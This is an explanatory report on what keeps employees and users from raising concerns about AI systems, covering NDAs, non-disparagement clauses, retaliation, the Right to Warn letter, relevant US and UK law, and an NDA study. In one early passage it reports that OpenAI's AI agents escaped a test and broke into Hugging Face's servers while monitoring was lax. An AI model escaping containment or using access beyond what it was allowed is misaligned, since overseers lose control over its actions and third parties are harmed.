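# Barriers to employee and user dissent over AI systems: non-disclosure agreements, missing ethics review and retaliation

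## Who raises concerns about AI systems, and what stands in their way

People dissent over an AI system when they object to how a company or public body builds, tests, sells or uses it. They may object inside the organisation, to an authority or in public. Some of them are whistleblowers, people with inside knowledge who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The law treats whistleblowers differently from other dissenters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for individuals, "generally employees", who report misconduct, illegal activities, fraud or other wrongdoing. Customers usually fall outside that definition, as do employees who merely think a product is a bad idea.

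Insiders matter because outsiders seldom see the evidence. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, spanning 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. In at least 90% of the cases, the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault. In a more recent case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter in which twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives say that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could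 ship on time.

### What each person can see and lose

| Who | What they can see | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Test results, internal warnings, launch plans | Job, company shares, references, standing in a small industry |
| Contractors | The part of the system they work on | The current contract and the next one |
| Data labellers, who grade or tag examples for training | Raw answers, and the instructions for grading them | Paid tasks, often with no notice |
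| Users | What the system did in their own case | Access to a service they may depend on |
| Independent testers | Behaviour across many deliberate trials | Their account, or the cost of a lawsuit |

Employees of organisations that buy AI rather than build it can be best placed to see its problems. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports on a worker at the US Department of Veterans Affairs whose data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims. The department approved his blog, then let him go.

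Contractors and labellers may see as much as staff do but have fewer places to report it. The Future of Life Institute asks AI companies in its questionnaire *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) whether contractors and former employees get fewer reporting channels, a shorter list of reportable issues or weaker protection from retaliation. When a labeller works through an outsourcing firm, a complaint to that firm may never reach anyone who can change the model.

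Users see only the answers they are given, so a woman whom a chatbot tells to rest can't know what it would have told a man. Independent testers can find out by running the same question hundreds of times with one detail changed. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage such testing. Some developers have retaliated against researchers for their findings. Testers therefore ask for a safe harbour, a promise or rule that good-faith testing will not lead to a lawsuit or a closed account.

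### An engineer six weeks before launch

In a hypothetical case, an engineer in California is testing a health chatbot that will launch in six weeks. When test patients describe heart-attack symptoms, it sends 88 of 100 men to emergency care but only 70 of 100 women.

So the chatbot fails 12 men and 30 women, two and a half times as many. The 95% interval around the 18-point difference runs from roughly 7 to 29 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide in samples of this size. The test could still be at fault, for instance if the women's cases described vaguer symptoms. A manager might also reasonably argue that the chatbot is better than no advice and that an update can fix the problem later. The engineer's concern is worth raising even if the engineer doesn't win that argument, but someone with the power to delay the launch has to look at the numbers within six weeks.

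### Agreements, missing review and retaliation

Legal agreements can deter employees from raising concerns in the first place. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing information the company treats as confidential. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with public information. If the engineer has signed both, and both are enforceable, publishing the test results would breach the NDA, and calling the chatbot badly made after it goes on sale would breach the non-disparagement clause. Refusing to sign can also cost an employee money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity (company shares or units already earned as pay) by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Such contracts can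 also inhibit conversations that the company itself has arranged. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees might fear breaching confidentiality when they talk to an outside reviewer.

Lack of review is a different barrier, because an engineer may be free to talk and still find that no one has to listen. Universities and hospitals have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that must approve research on people before it starts and can refuse it. Ethics review is a broader term for any examination of a project's effects on people by someone outside the team running it. Many commercial product tests go ahead without either. Coventry University's ethics board approved a questionnaire from AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, asking staff at the leading AI companies what keeps them from speaking up. The health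 chatbot could reach far more people than that questionnaire without being reviewed by any such board.

Most large companies have an internal channel for reporting concerns, such as a hotline, a compliance officer or a board committee, but it does not necessarily give anyone the power to hold a launch. In the survey of software practitioners in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 25% felt they had no power to step in when their employer's software raised an ethical problem, and 19% were unsure whether more senior colleagues would consider their concerns. People can feel this way even without a gagging clause or a threat. Having ethics as one's job does not seem to remove the difficulty. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports interviews with 25 ethics workers at technology companies. Their colleagues mostly approved of their goals, but the workers still met friction from several directions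 when they tried to put those goals into practice.

Retaliation is harm that an employer does to someone for raising a concern, and it ranges from dismissal to exclusion from projects. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases, and fear of it was a discouraging factor in over 40%. These figures don't show how likely an engineer is to face retaliation, because the sample includes only well-known whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. This selection could bias the retaliation rate in either direction, since punished whistleblowers make better news stories, but people whom an employer silenced altogether never appear on public lists.

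Retaliation is also hard to prove. The law forbids punishing workers for a protected disclosure, a report that qualifies because of its content, who makes it and who receives it, but the worker must still connect the report to the punishment. Some laws ease this with a contributing-factor test, under which the worker need only show that the report played some part. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an evaluator that OpenAI had brought in, and that talking to METR was his job. The public record does not settle who is right, but colleagues may become more careful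 either way.

Removing one barrier does not remove the others. If a court voided the engineer's NDA, there would still be no reviewer with the power to stop the launch. A review board with that power would help with this chatbot but would do little for the engineer whose manager stops inviting them to meetings.

People facing these barriers must decide whether to stay, speak or leave, a choice the economist Albert Hirschman set out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or complain to try to repair it (voice). Loyalty affects which they choose, since attached people put off leaving and then either speak up or keep quiet. Departures show an organisation only that something is wrong, while complaints can explain the problem. When leaving is easy, fewer people complain, because those who care most about quality tend to leave first. *A Primer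 on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives the example of Jacob Coxon, a mathematics graduate who quit Anthropic on principle over AI's threat to humanity and the company's own conduct. Each such departure leaves a company with one fewer internal critic. The model fits employment imperfectly because managers have authority over the employees who complain and may mistake complaints for disloyalty. A non-disparagement clause in an exit agreement then prevents employees from leaving in order to speak. For users, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) turns exit and voice into practical questions, including whether people can withdraw from a system without risk, whether a competing system exists, and whether they have a clear channel for proposals.

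### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By TIME's count, 11 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only current employee of either company to do so. All four signatories still working at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

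The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are. The companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Until effective government oversight exists, the signatories reasoned, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements allow them to raise concerns only with the company that may be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal activity, while many of the risks "are not yet regulated". Legislators have since written some laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models as each law defines them, but a practice can still be dangerous without being illegal.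 The engineer's 18-point gap, for example, could cost lives, yet it is not clear that it breaks any law.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

1. The company will neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticising it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by holding back vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
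3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last demand is the most contentious, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should begin with an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. They said employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public until then. They did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and a company and a frustrated employee will probably disagree about that.

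OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate is crucial. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, its spokeswoman also pointed to an anonymous hotline, running since April, and a new safety committee. Google did not respond to requests for comment. A company hotline meets only part of the demand, which was for an anonymous process that also included regulators and an independent organisation.

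Juliette Powell, who has studied employee protests for years, doubted that the letter would achieve much. She told TechRepublic that open letters from employees alone "don't amount to much without the support of the public". Her view gets some support from the timing, since OpenAI had promised in May to drop its harshest exit terms, after press coverage but before the letter came out. However, AIWI credits the whole episode with influencing several pieces of legislation, including a 2025 California law. Some signatories have also continued their careers in AI, including Nanda, who still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two former OpenAI employees who now work at Anthropic.

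### Why companies want confidentiality

A worried employee might share some of the companies' reasons for secrecy. A rival that learns how a firm trains its models benefits from research it didn't pay for. Other details could help an attacker. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts information about which employees can access internal models among the more sensitive details. A list of those employees would help someone trying to steal a model.

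Companies also want staff to be candid with one another. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to the 2024 letter for this reason. In a post that TIME quoted, he wrote that safety work needs trust and that colleagues have to know "we will keep their confidences", and he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". People who expect their words to appear in the press write less down, and the safety team then learns less. OpenAI made the same argument about the 2026 firings when it said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

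This argument's weak point, as TIME's reporters observed, is that it depends partly on the leadership behaving responsibly. The dismissed researchers also appeal to trust and want candid discussion, but they draw the opposite conclusion about who should take part in it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the people closest to the risks need to work in high-trust ways with outside experts as well as with each other, and that fear and unclear rules get in the way.

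Other motives are harder to defend. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out that a review showing a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly may help to establish negligence in a later lawsuit. A memo from the chatbot engineer would have the same effect, so it gives the company a reason to fix the fault and also a reason to wish nobody had written it down. Some secrecy also protects no confidential information. AIWI told the news site Transformer, for *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter in response to its whistleblowing campaign.

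Much of the conflict eases when different recipients get different levels of detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends giving the public high-level summaries and sending sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties through the secure channels that auditors already use. Those channels would suit the engineer's finding that the chatbot sends 88% of men and 70% of women to emergency care, because it reveals nothing about how to build a rival product.

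## Checking what an employment or exit agreement forbids

The chatbot engineer could show a regulator the 18-point gap without helping a rival, but may have signed a promise not to disclose it. That promise could be in any of several documents. *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) mentions the forms that new hires must sign, staff handbooks and codes of conduct, severance agreements, settlements and arbitration agreements. A worker who holds company shares also needs to check the share plan's rules. The dates of these documents matter because a later agreement may replace an earlier one or leave it in force.

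### Terms at hiring

The confidentiality clause usually comes first. In research that Arnow-Richman and colleagues cite, 73% of workers in computer or mathematical jobs reported having an NDA. How much an NDA forbids depends on its definition of confidential information. A narrow definition might cover only source code and customer data. The Weinstein Company's definition covered any non-public information "concerning the personal, social, or business activities of the Company". Under wording that broad, the chatbot's test results are confidential, and so is the fact that a manager ignored them. Many of these clauses have no end date, so they still apply long after the worker leaves. Data labellers may owe a duty of confidentiality to both an outsourcing firm and its client.

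Trade-secret terms overlap with confidentiality terms but cover less. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The duty not to disclose it lasts as long as the information stays secret, and it exists under statute even if the worker signed nothing. Companies can argue that failed experiments qualify, since a rival would save money by knowing what not to try.

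Invention terms give the company permanent ownership of what employees create for their jobs, such as code, test scripts and reports. These terms don't forbid anyone to speak, but an engineer who emails the test results to a personal account may be taking company property as well as breaching confidentiality. California exempts inventions that employees make in their own time without the employer's equipment or secrets, unless the invention relates to the employer's business or comes out of the employee's work.

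An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and it normally still applies after the job ends. Companies say arbitration is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. The clause doesn't stop a worker from reporting to a government agency, but someone who loses their job over a report may have to argue the case in private, where colleagues with the same concern never see the evidence. Since 2022, US federal law has let workers take sexual assault and sexual harassment claims to court despite such a clause.

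Some contracts also include a non-compete clause, which delays a move to a rival. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes DeepMind clauses that keep some staff out of the industry for up to a year. Google defended the clauses as standard. California courts generally refuse to enforce non-competes against employees. Where non-competes are enforceable, they make it harder to resign in protest, but they don't restrict what the person says afterwards.

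### Terms at exit

Non-disparagement clauses typically appear in severance agreements, although some companies put them in the employment contract. The task-hiring company TaskRabbit barred employees from disparaging it "in any manner likely to be harmful to them or their business". Truth is a defence to defamation, but it may not be a defence to breaking a clause like this one. Many non-disparagement clauses last indefinitely. Some are mutual, so the company also promises not to criticise the employee, which someone leaving after a bitter dispute may want.

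Another term can require signatories to keep the agreement itself secret, which prevents them from explaining their silence or asking former colleagues whether they received the same terms.

The consequences of refusing to sign matter as much as the agreement's wording. Severance is usually new money, so a worker who turns it down is no worse off than before. If the company instead threatens to cancel vested equity, refusing means losing compensation already earned. A threat to block share sales can be almost as effective, because shares in a private company have no open market and a former employee excluded from the company's organised sales may be unable to sell.

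### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI combined all of these exit terms. Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting in its governance and safety teams for two years, announced his resignation on the discussion site LessWrong in April 2024 without mentioning the exit agreement. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment there that he had refused to sign it, and said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. According to AIWI, news outlets valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million to $2 million. On those figures, losing it would have left the family with $300,000 to $350,000.

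Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he couldn't support the criticism with confidential evidence because the confidentiality agreement he had signed at hiring still applied.

Six days later Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, published the terms. Piper wrote that the agreement forbade former employees from criticising OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", and that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that they stayed hidden for so long because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and so could not talk about them.

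OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known the agreements allowed the company to do so. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those provisions. In a memo to former employees, OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, which would mean it never took Kokotajlo's equity. The company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual.

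It is hard to tell how fully OpenAI kept the second promise. AIWI counts five people who have disclosed their release, while a LessWrong post estimated that over 500 may have signed. Others may have been released without announcing it. The releases also varied. A former employee commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that an informal email had offered release from the non-disparagement clause and a ban on soliciting staff, but not from the whole agreement, which some others had been offered. Former OpenAI employees should therefore keep the exact message they received and compare it with what they signed.

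### The complaint to the SEC

The memo dealt with OpenAI's own paperwork but did not settle whether the old agreements had been legal. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, whistleblowers asked the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investor fraud, to investigate. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes the letter, which was sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers and referred to a formal complaint they had already filed. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave a copy of the letter to the Associated Press.

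The letter alleged four faults in the agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements were themselves confidential, even though they contained violations of securities law.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for people whose reports lead to successful cases.

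OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Five senators asked Altman in a letter that July to confirm that OpenAI had dropped any provision that could penalise employees for raising concerns. In August, Grassley asked him about possible SEC investigations and how many employees had sought to give information to federal authorities.

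AIWI reports that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint, so employees at other companies can't treat it as a precedent. The lack of disclosure doesn't clear OpenAI either, because the SEC normally investigates in private and may close a case without comment.

### Anthropic's change and the dispute at Google DeepMind

Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. After people began discussing them publicly in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had already signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreement. Lifting the secrecy was useful in itself, because former employees could then compare how the company was treating them.

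The dispute at Google DeepMind began with the resignation of Sofia Liguori, who joined in May 2023 and worked on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. She came to object to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel, and to Google's April 2026 agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at secret or highly sensitive military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned on 20 October.

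Liguori then criticised Google in public despite a non-disparagement clause with no end date. She told Breese that she had always been ready for Google to fire her, but that "being sued by Google is different". Much of what she criticised was already public, so a confidentiality clause alone would have left her free to discuss it.

Her example led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, and they found similar lifetime clauses, according to Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clauses, according to a Washington Post report of 3 November cited in Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). Many had accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job, so they had been bound by it for years before anyone thought of resigning.

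In response, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Google also removed the post-employment restriction from contracts for new hires, but IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that existing contracts did not change. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Staff want the clause removed from the old contracts too, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google hasn't disclosed how many people have these older contracts.

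The staff have a point, because a written release ends the duty, whereas a promise not to enforce leaves it in the contract, where a later executive could try to enforce it. A court might hold Google to the promise if a former employee had relied on it, but that person would have to go to court to find out. The promise also does not protect current employees, who could still face discipline for speaking.

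Outside ratings would not have revealed the problem. In the Future of Life Institute's January 2026 index, as AIWI summarises it, Google and OpenAI scored 7 out of 10 on whether their NDAs and non-disparagement agreements leave room for safety whistleblowing. Anthropic scored 10, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero. The scores are based on what companies have said publicly about their agreements, so they can't replace reading one's own contract.

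### What a US contract cannot forbid

No general US law voids silencing clauses. Several laws each protect speech about certain subjects or to certain listeners, so a worker needs to know what each law covers and what it doesn't.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 concerns reports to the SEC itself. Under the rule, which Bishop quotes in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, "No person may take any action to impede" someone who wants to talk to SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding, with an exception for certain information about legal representation. Bishop notes that "person" could seemingly mean anyone, so the rule may also apply to companies whose shares don't trade publicly. The rule doesn't protect a conversation with a journalist, or a report about a danger that has nothing to do with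 investors.

The SEC can punish a company for a clause it has never enforced. Foot Locker had asked departing staff to waive any whistleblower award in return for severance. The SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026) says the agency knew of no case where the company enforced the waiver or a former employee stayed silent because of it. The SEC found that the clause "nonetheless raised impediments" because it took away a reason to report. Foot Locker had begun phasing out the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, and settled without admitting the findings.

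Foot Locker's penalty was $148,000, or $1,000 for each of 148 agreements. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) identifies the settlement as the first of its kind since January 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) notes that many earlier penalties were much larger. J.P. Morgan, for example, paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements with its clients. At Foot Locker's rate, an SEC fine on OpenAI for 500 agreements would be $500,000, less than a third of the equity that Kokotajlo alone stood to lose. A fine that size would hardly deter a large AI company, though the publicity might.

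The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that leaves it out can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee under the Act. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the press. It also covers only trade-secret claims, so an employer could still try to sue for breach of contract.

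The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 makes NDAs and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in sexual assault and harassment disputes if the worker signed them before the dispute arose. It doesn't cover a settlement signed afterwards, and it doesn't protect someone whose concern is a faulty AI model.

California's Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, covers more subjects. Employers there can't use these clauses to stop workers from discussing "unlawful acts in the workplace", including harassment, discrimination and other conduct the worker has reason to believe is unlawful. Employers may still protect trade secrets, and confidential information that doesn't involve such acts.

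That law came out of a dispute at Pinterest. Ifeoma Ozoma, who worked on public policy there, resigned in May 2020 and filed a complaint with California's civil rights agency. The next month she broke an NDA to speak publicly about her treatment. She and a colleague, Aerica Shimizu Banks, said Pinterest had underpaid them and retaliated when they called for change. Pinterest said it had investigated their complaints and treated both women fairly. California already stopped settlements from hiding claims of sexual harassment or sex discrimination, but not claims of racial discrimination. Ozoma and Banks, who are Black women, were alleging both racial and sex discrimination. Ozoma worked on the new bill with State Senator Connie Leyva, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2021.

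Ozoma then joined several investment groups in filing a shareholder proposal that asked Apple to assess the risks of clauses that conceal harassment and discrimination. Apple replied that it didn't use such clauses and asked the SEC to let it leave the proposal off the ballot. The SEC refused, and shareholders voted for the proposal in March 2022. That December, Apple published an audit and promised not to enforce any terms that might limit people's ability to speak about unlawful conduct. Google and Apple extended Silenced No More protections to all their employees. Because these protections concern unlawful conduct, they would not clearly cover someone like Liguori who objects to a military contract that may be legal. Ozoma also helped launch *The Tech Worker Handbook*, a free online guide for people deciding whether to speak out.

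Labour law also limits what these agreements can forbid, but the protection is uncertain. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer broke the law merely by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, because such terms discourage workers from exercising their right to act together over pay and conditions. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing the board's broader reasoning, and in February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on enforcing the ruling. The withdrawal didn't overturn the ruling, but a board with a different majority could, so anyone relying on it in 2026 should first check that it still stands. The ruling doesn't protect most supervisors, and it doesn't clearly protect product criticism unrelated to working conditions.

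California employers can't adopt policies that stop staff from reporting suspected violations of law to a government agency. The state's 2025 frontier AI law also bans contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks. A bill in Congress would make waivers of AI whistleblowers' rights unenforceable.

### Limits in the UK

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term, including one in a settlement agreement, to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A DeepMind researcher whose report met the Act's tests could therefore make it despite the lifetime clause. Section 43J doesn't cover criticism that fails those tests, even if it is true and important.

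Parliament has since passed the Employment Rights Act 2025, which voids terms that try to stop a worker from alleging harassment or discrimination (Index on Censorship, 2026). The Act became law on 18 December 2025, but ministers are bringing it into force in stages, so workers may need to check whether this provision applies yet. Like the Speak Out Act, it would not help someone whose only complaint is that a model is dangerous.

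### Why an unenforceable clause can still deter

A worker can't know for certain that a clause is unenforceable until a court rules on it, and someone has to risk breaking it first. Suppose a departing employee has $1.7 million in vested equity, and a lawyer puts the chance of losing it at only 5%. The expected loss from speaking is still $85,000, before legal fees. An employee with little to gain personally from speaking may reasonably decide to keep quiet.

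A former employee can spend years and a great deal of money fighting a lawsuit, even if the company loses, while the suit costs a company the size of Google very little. Secrecy terms make this worse by stopping signatories from comparing legal advice or hiring a lawyer together. Some employers may count on these effects. Arnow-Richman and colleagues write that lawyers regularly encourage firms to use broad NDAs partly to discourage employees from revealing bad experiences at work, and they cite evidence that online reviews of employers are more critical in states that limit NDAs. An anonymous DeepMind employee said of Google's clause, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

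A company may also keep a broad term for more innocent reasons. Companies often reuse standard contracts for years without considering every clause, and their lawyers may prefer too much protection to too little. An employee reading the contract can't tell why the term is there, and it may have the same effect whatever the reason.

A clause doesn't deter people who don't realise what it covers, so publicity about a harsh agreement may make some former employees more cautious for a time. The former OpenAI employee who described the partial release by email had assumed that nobody could mean the non-disparagement clause as strictly as it read. This person, who had since sold all their OpenAI shares, had probably never considered that the company could take back equity. More recent legal advice was that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

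### What the chatbot engineer can do

Suppose the engineer signed a confidentiality agreement, an invention assignment and an arbitration agreement at hiring, and is now considering an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause. Whether the engineer may disclose information depends heavily on who would receive it.

| What the engineer wants to do | Main obstacle | How far the law helps in California |
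|---|---|---|
| Report the gap to a manager or compliance officer | Usually none | The clauses rarely forbid it |
| Show the results to a personal lawyer | Confidentiality clause | Trade-secret immunity, if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law |
| Send them to a health or consumer regulator | Confidentiality clause, or a term requiring the company's consent | Good protection if the engineer reasonably suspects a violation; doubtful if the chatbot is dangerous but legal |
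| Send them to the SEC | The same | Rule 21F-17, if the company may have misled investors, for instance by claiming equal accuracy for men and women |
| Give them to a journalist | Confidentiality clause | Little, because the harm is to customers and may not count as an unlawful act in the workplace |
| Criticise the chatbot after launch, using only public information | Non-disparagement clause, if signed | Little, for the same reason |

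The arbitration agreement doesn't block any of these steps, but it could require the engineer to take a retaliation claim to arbitration instead of court. The invention assignment is a reason to leave the test files on company systems and to ask a lawyer before copying anything.

If the engineer resigns, the exit agreement is the only document still open to negotiation. California employers that put a non-disparagement clause in such an agreement must tell the employee about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so. The engineer could ask for the right to disclose the agreement and for an exception allowing reports to any government agency without notifying the company or waiving whistleblower awards. An exception for public criticism about safety would be more valuable, but the company is more likely to refuse it. The engineer should also ask in writing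 whether refusing to sign affects shares that have already vested. If it affects only severance, the engineer will know how much money they would give up to remain free to criticise the chatbot.

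## Measuring how much non-disclosure agreements keep people quiet

An anonymous DeepMind employee called Google's clause a way to intimidate people, but one account can't show how many employees such clauses silence. Nobody records the warnings that employees decide not to give. A survey would also miss some of these employees, because people who think an NDA forbids them from talking about the company may not answer.

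Comparing industries that use many NDAs with industries that use few doesn't show how much NDAs keep people quiet either. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) found in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* that ratings on Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously rate their employers, are higher in industries where NDAs are more common. NDAs might be hiding complaints there, but those industries also pay better, and a company whose secrets are safe may have more money to spend on its staff.

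Changes in state law help separate these explanations. When a state bars employers from using NDAs to hide certain kinds of misconduct, most jobs and employers stay the same. If workers there then start to say more than similar workers in other states, the old NDAs were probably keeping them quiet.

### The arithmetic of a before-and-after comparison

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The invented figures below are average employer ratings out of five, before and after one state narrows NDAs.

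| Where people work | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the new law, industries with many NDAs | 3.60 | 3.50 | −0.10 |
| Other states, industries with many NDAs | 3.60 | 3.62 | +0.02 |
| State with the new law, industries with few NDAs | 3.40 | 3.44 | +0.04 |
| Other states, industries with few NDAs | 3.40 | 3.41 | +0.01 |

In industries with many NDAs, ratings fell by 0.10 in the state with the new law and rose by 0.02 in states without it. The difference, −0.12, is a first estimate of the law's effect. But the state might also have raised its minimum wage that year, which could have made workers in every industry a little happier and hidden part of the fall.

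The NDA law hardly affects industries with few NDAs, so their ratings show how large that other influence was. Those ratings rose by 0.04 in the state with the new law and by 0.01 elsewhere, so something other than the law added 0.03. Subtracting that 0.03 from −0.12 gives −0.15. The method with this extra comparison is called triple differences.

The estimate is right only if, without the law, the gap between the two kinds of industry would have changed equally in both groups of states. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the gap changed equally in both groups in the years before the law. If it did, that is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out another shock arriving at the same time as the law.

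### What workers wrote on Glassdoor

The final version of the Glassdoor study, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2026), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). It uses laws that took effect in California in January 2019, New Jersey in March 2019 and Illinois in January 2020. All three laws limited the use of NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work but left trade secrets protected.

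Sockin and colleagues begin with a simple model of why people stay quiet. Workers risk legal trouble for breaking an NDA if they post bad news about their employer, but not if they post praise. They therefore withhold bad news more often than good news, which makes poor employers look much like decent ones. This harms job seekers, who can't tell which employers to avoid, and better employers, who can't stand out, though neither group had any say in the NDA.

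Workers can reduce the risk of posting a bad review by hiding their job title, but this makes the review less useful to readers. If the laws lowered that risk, workers should post more bad reviews and hide their job titles less often. The second prediction helps distinguish lower risk from greater unhappiness. People who post bad reviews normally hide more about themselves, so if workers had only become unhappier, more of them would probably hide their job titles.

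The main comparison in the 2022 version uses about 3.65 million reviews posted between January 2015 and June 2021. The researchers estimated NDA use in 15 industries from a survey of 33,000 workers by Payscale, a pay-comparison website. The share of workers with an NDA ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the final figures. Average ratings fell by about 6%, compared with about 5% in the working paper, and most of the fall was at companies that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and advice to management rose by 6%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more in the "cons" section but no more in the "pros" section.

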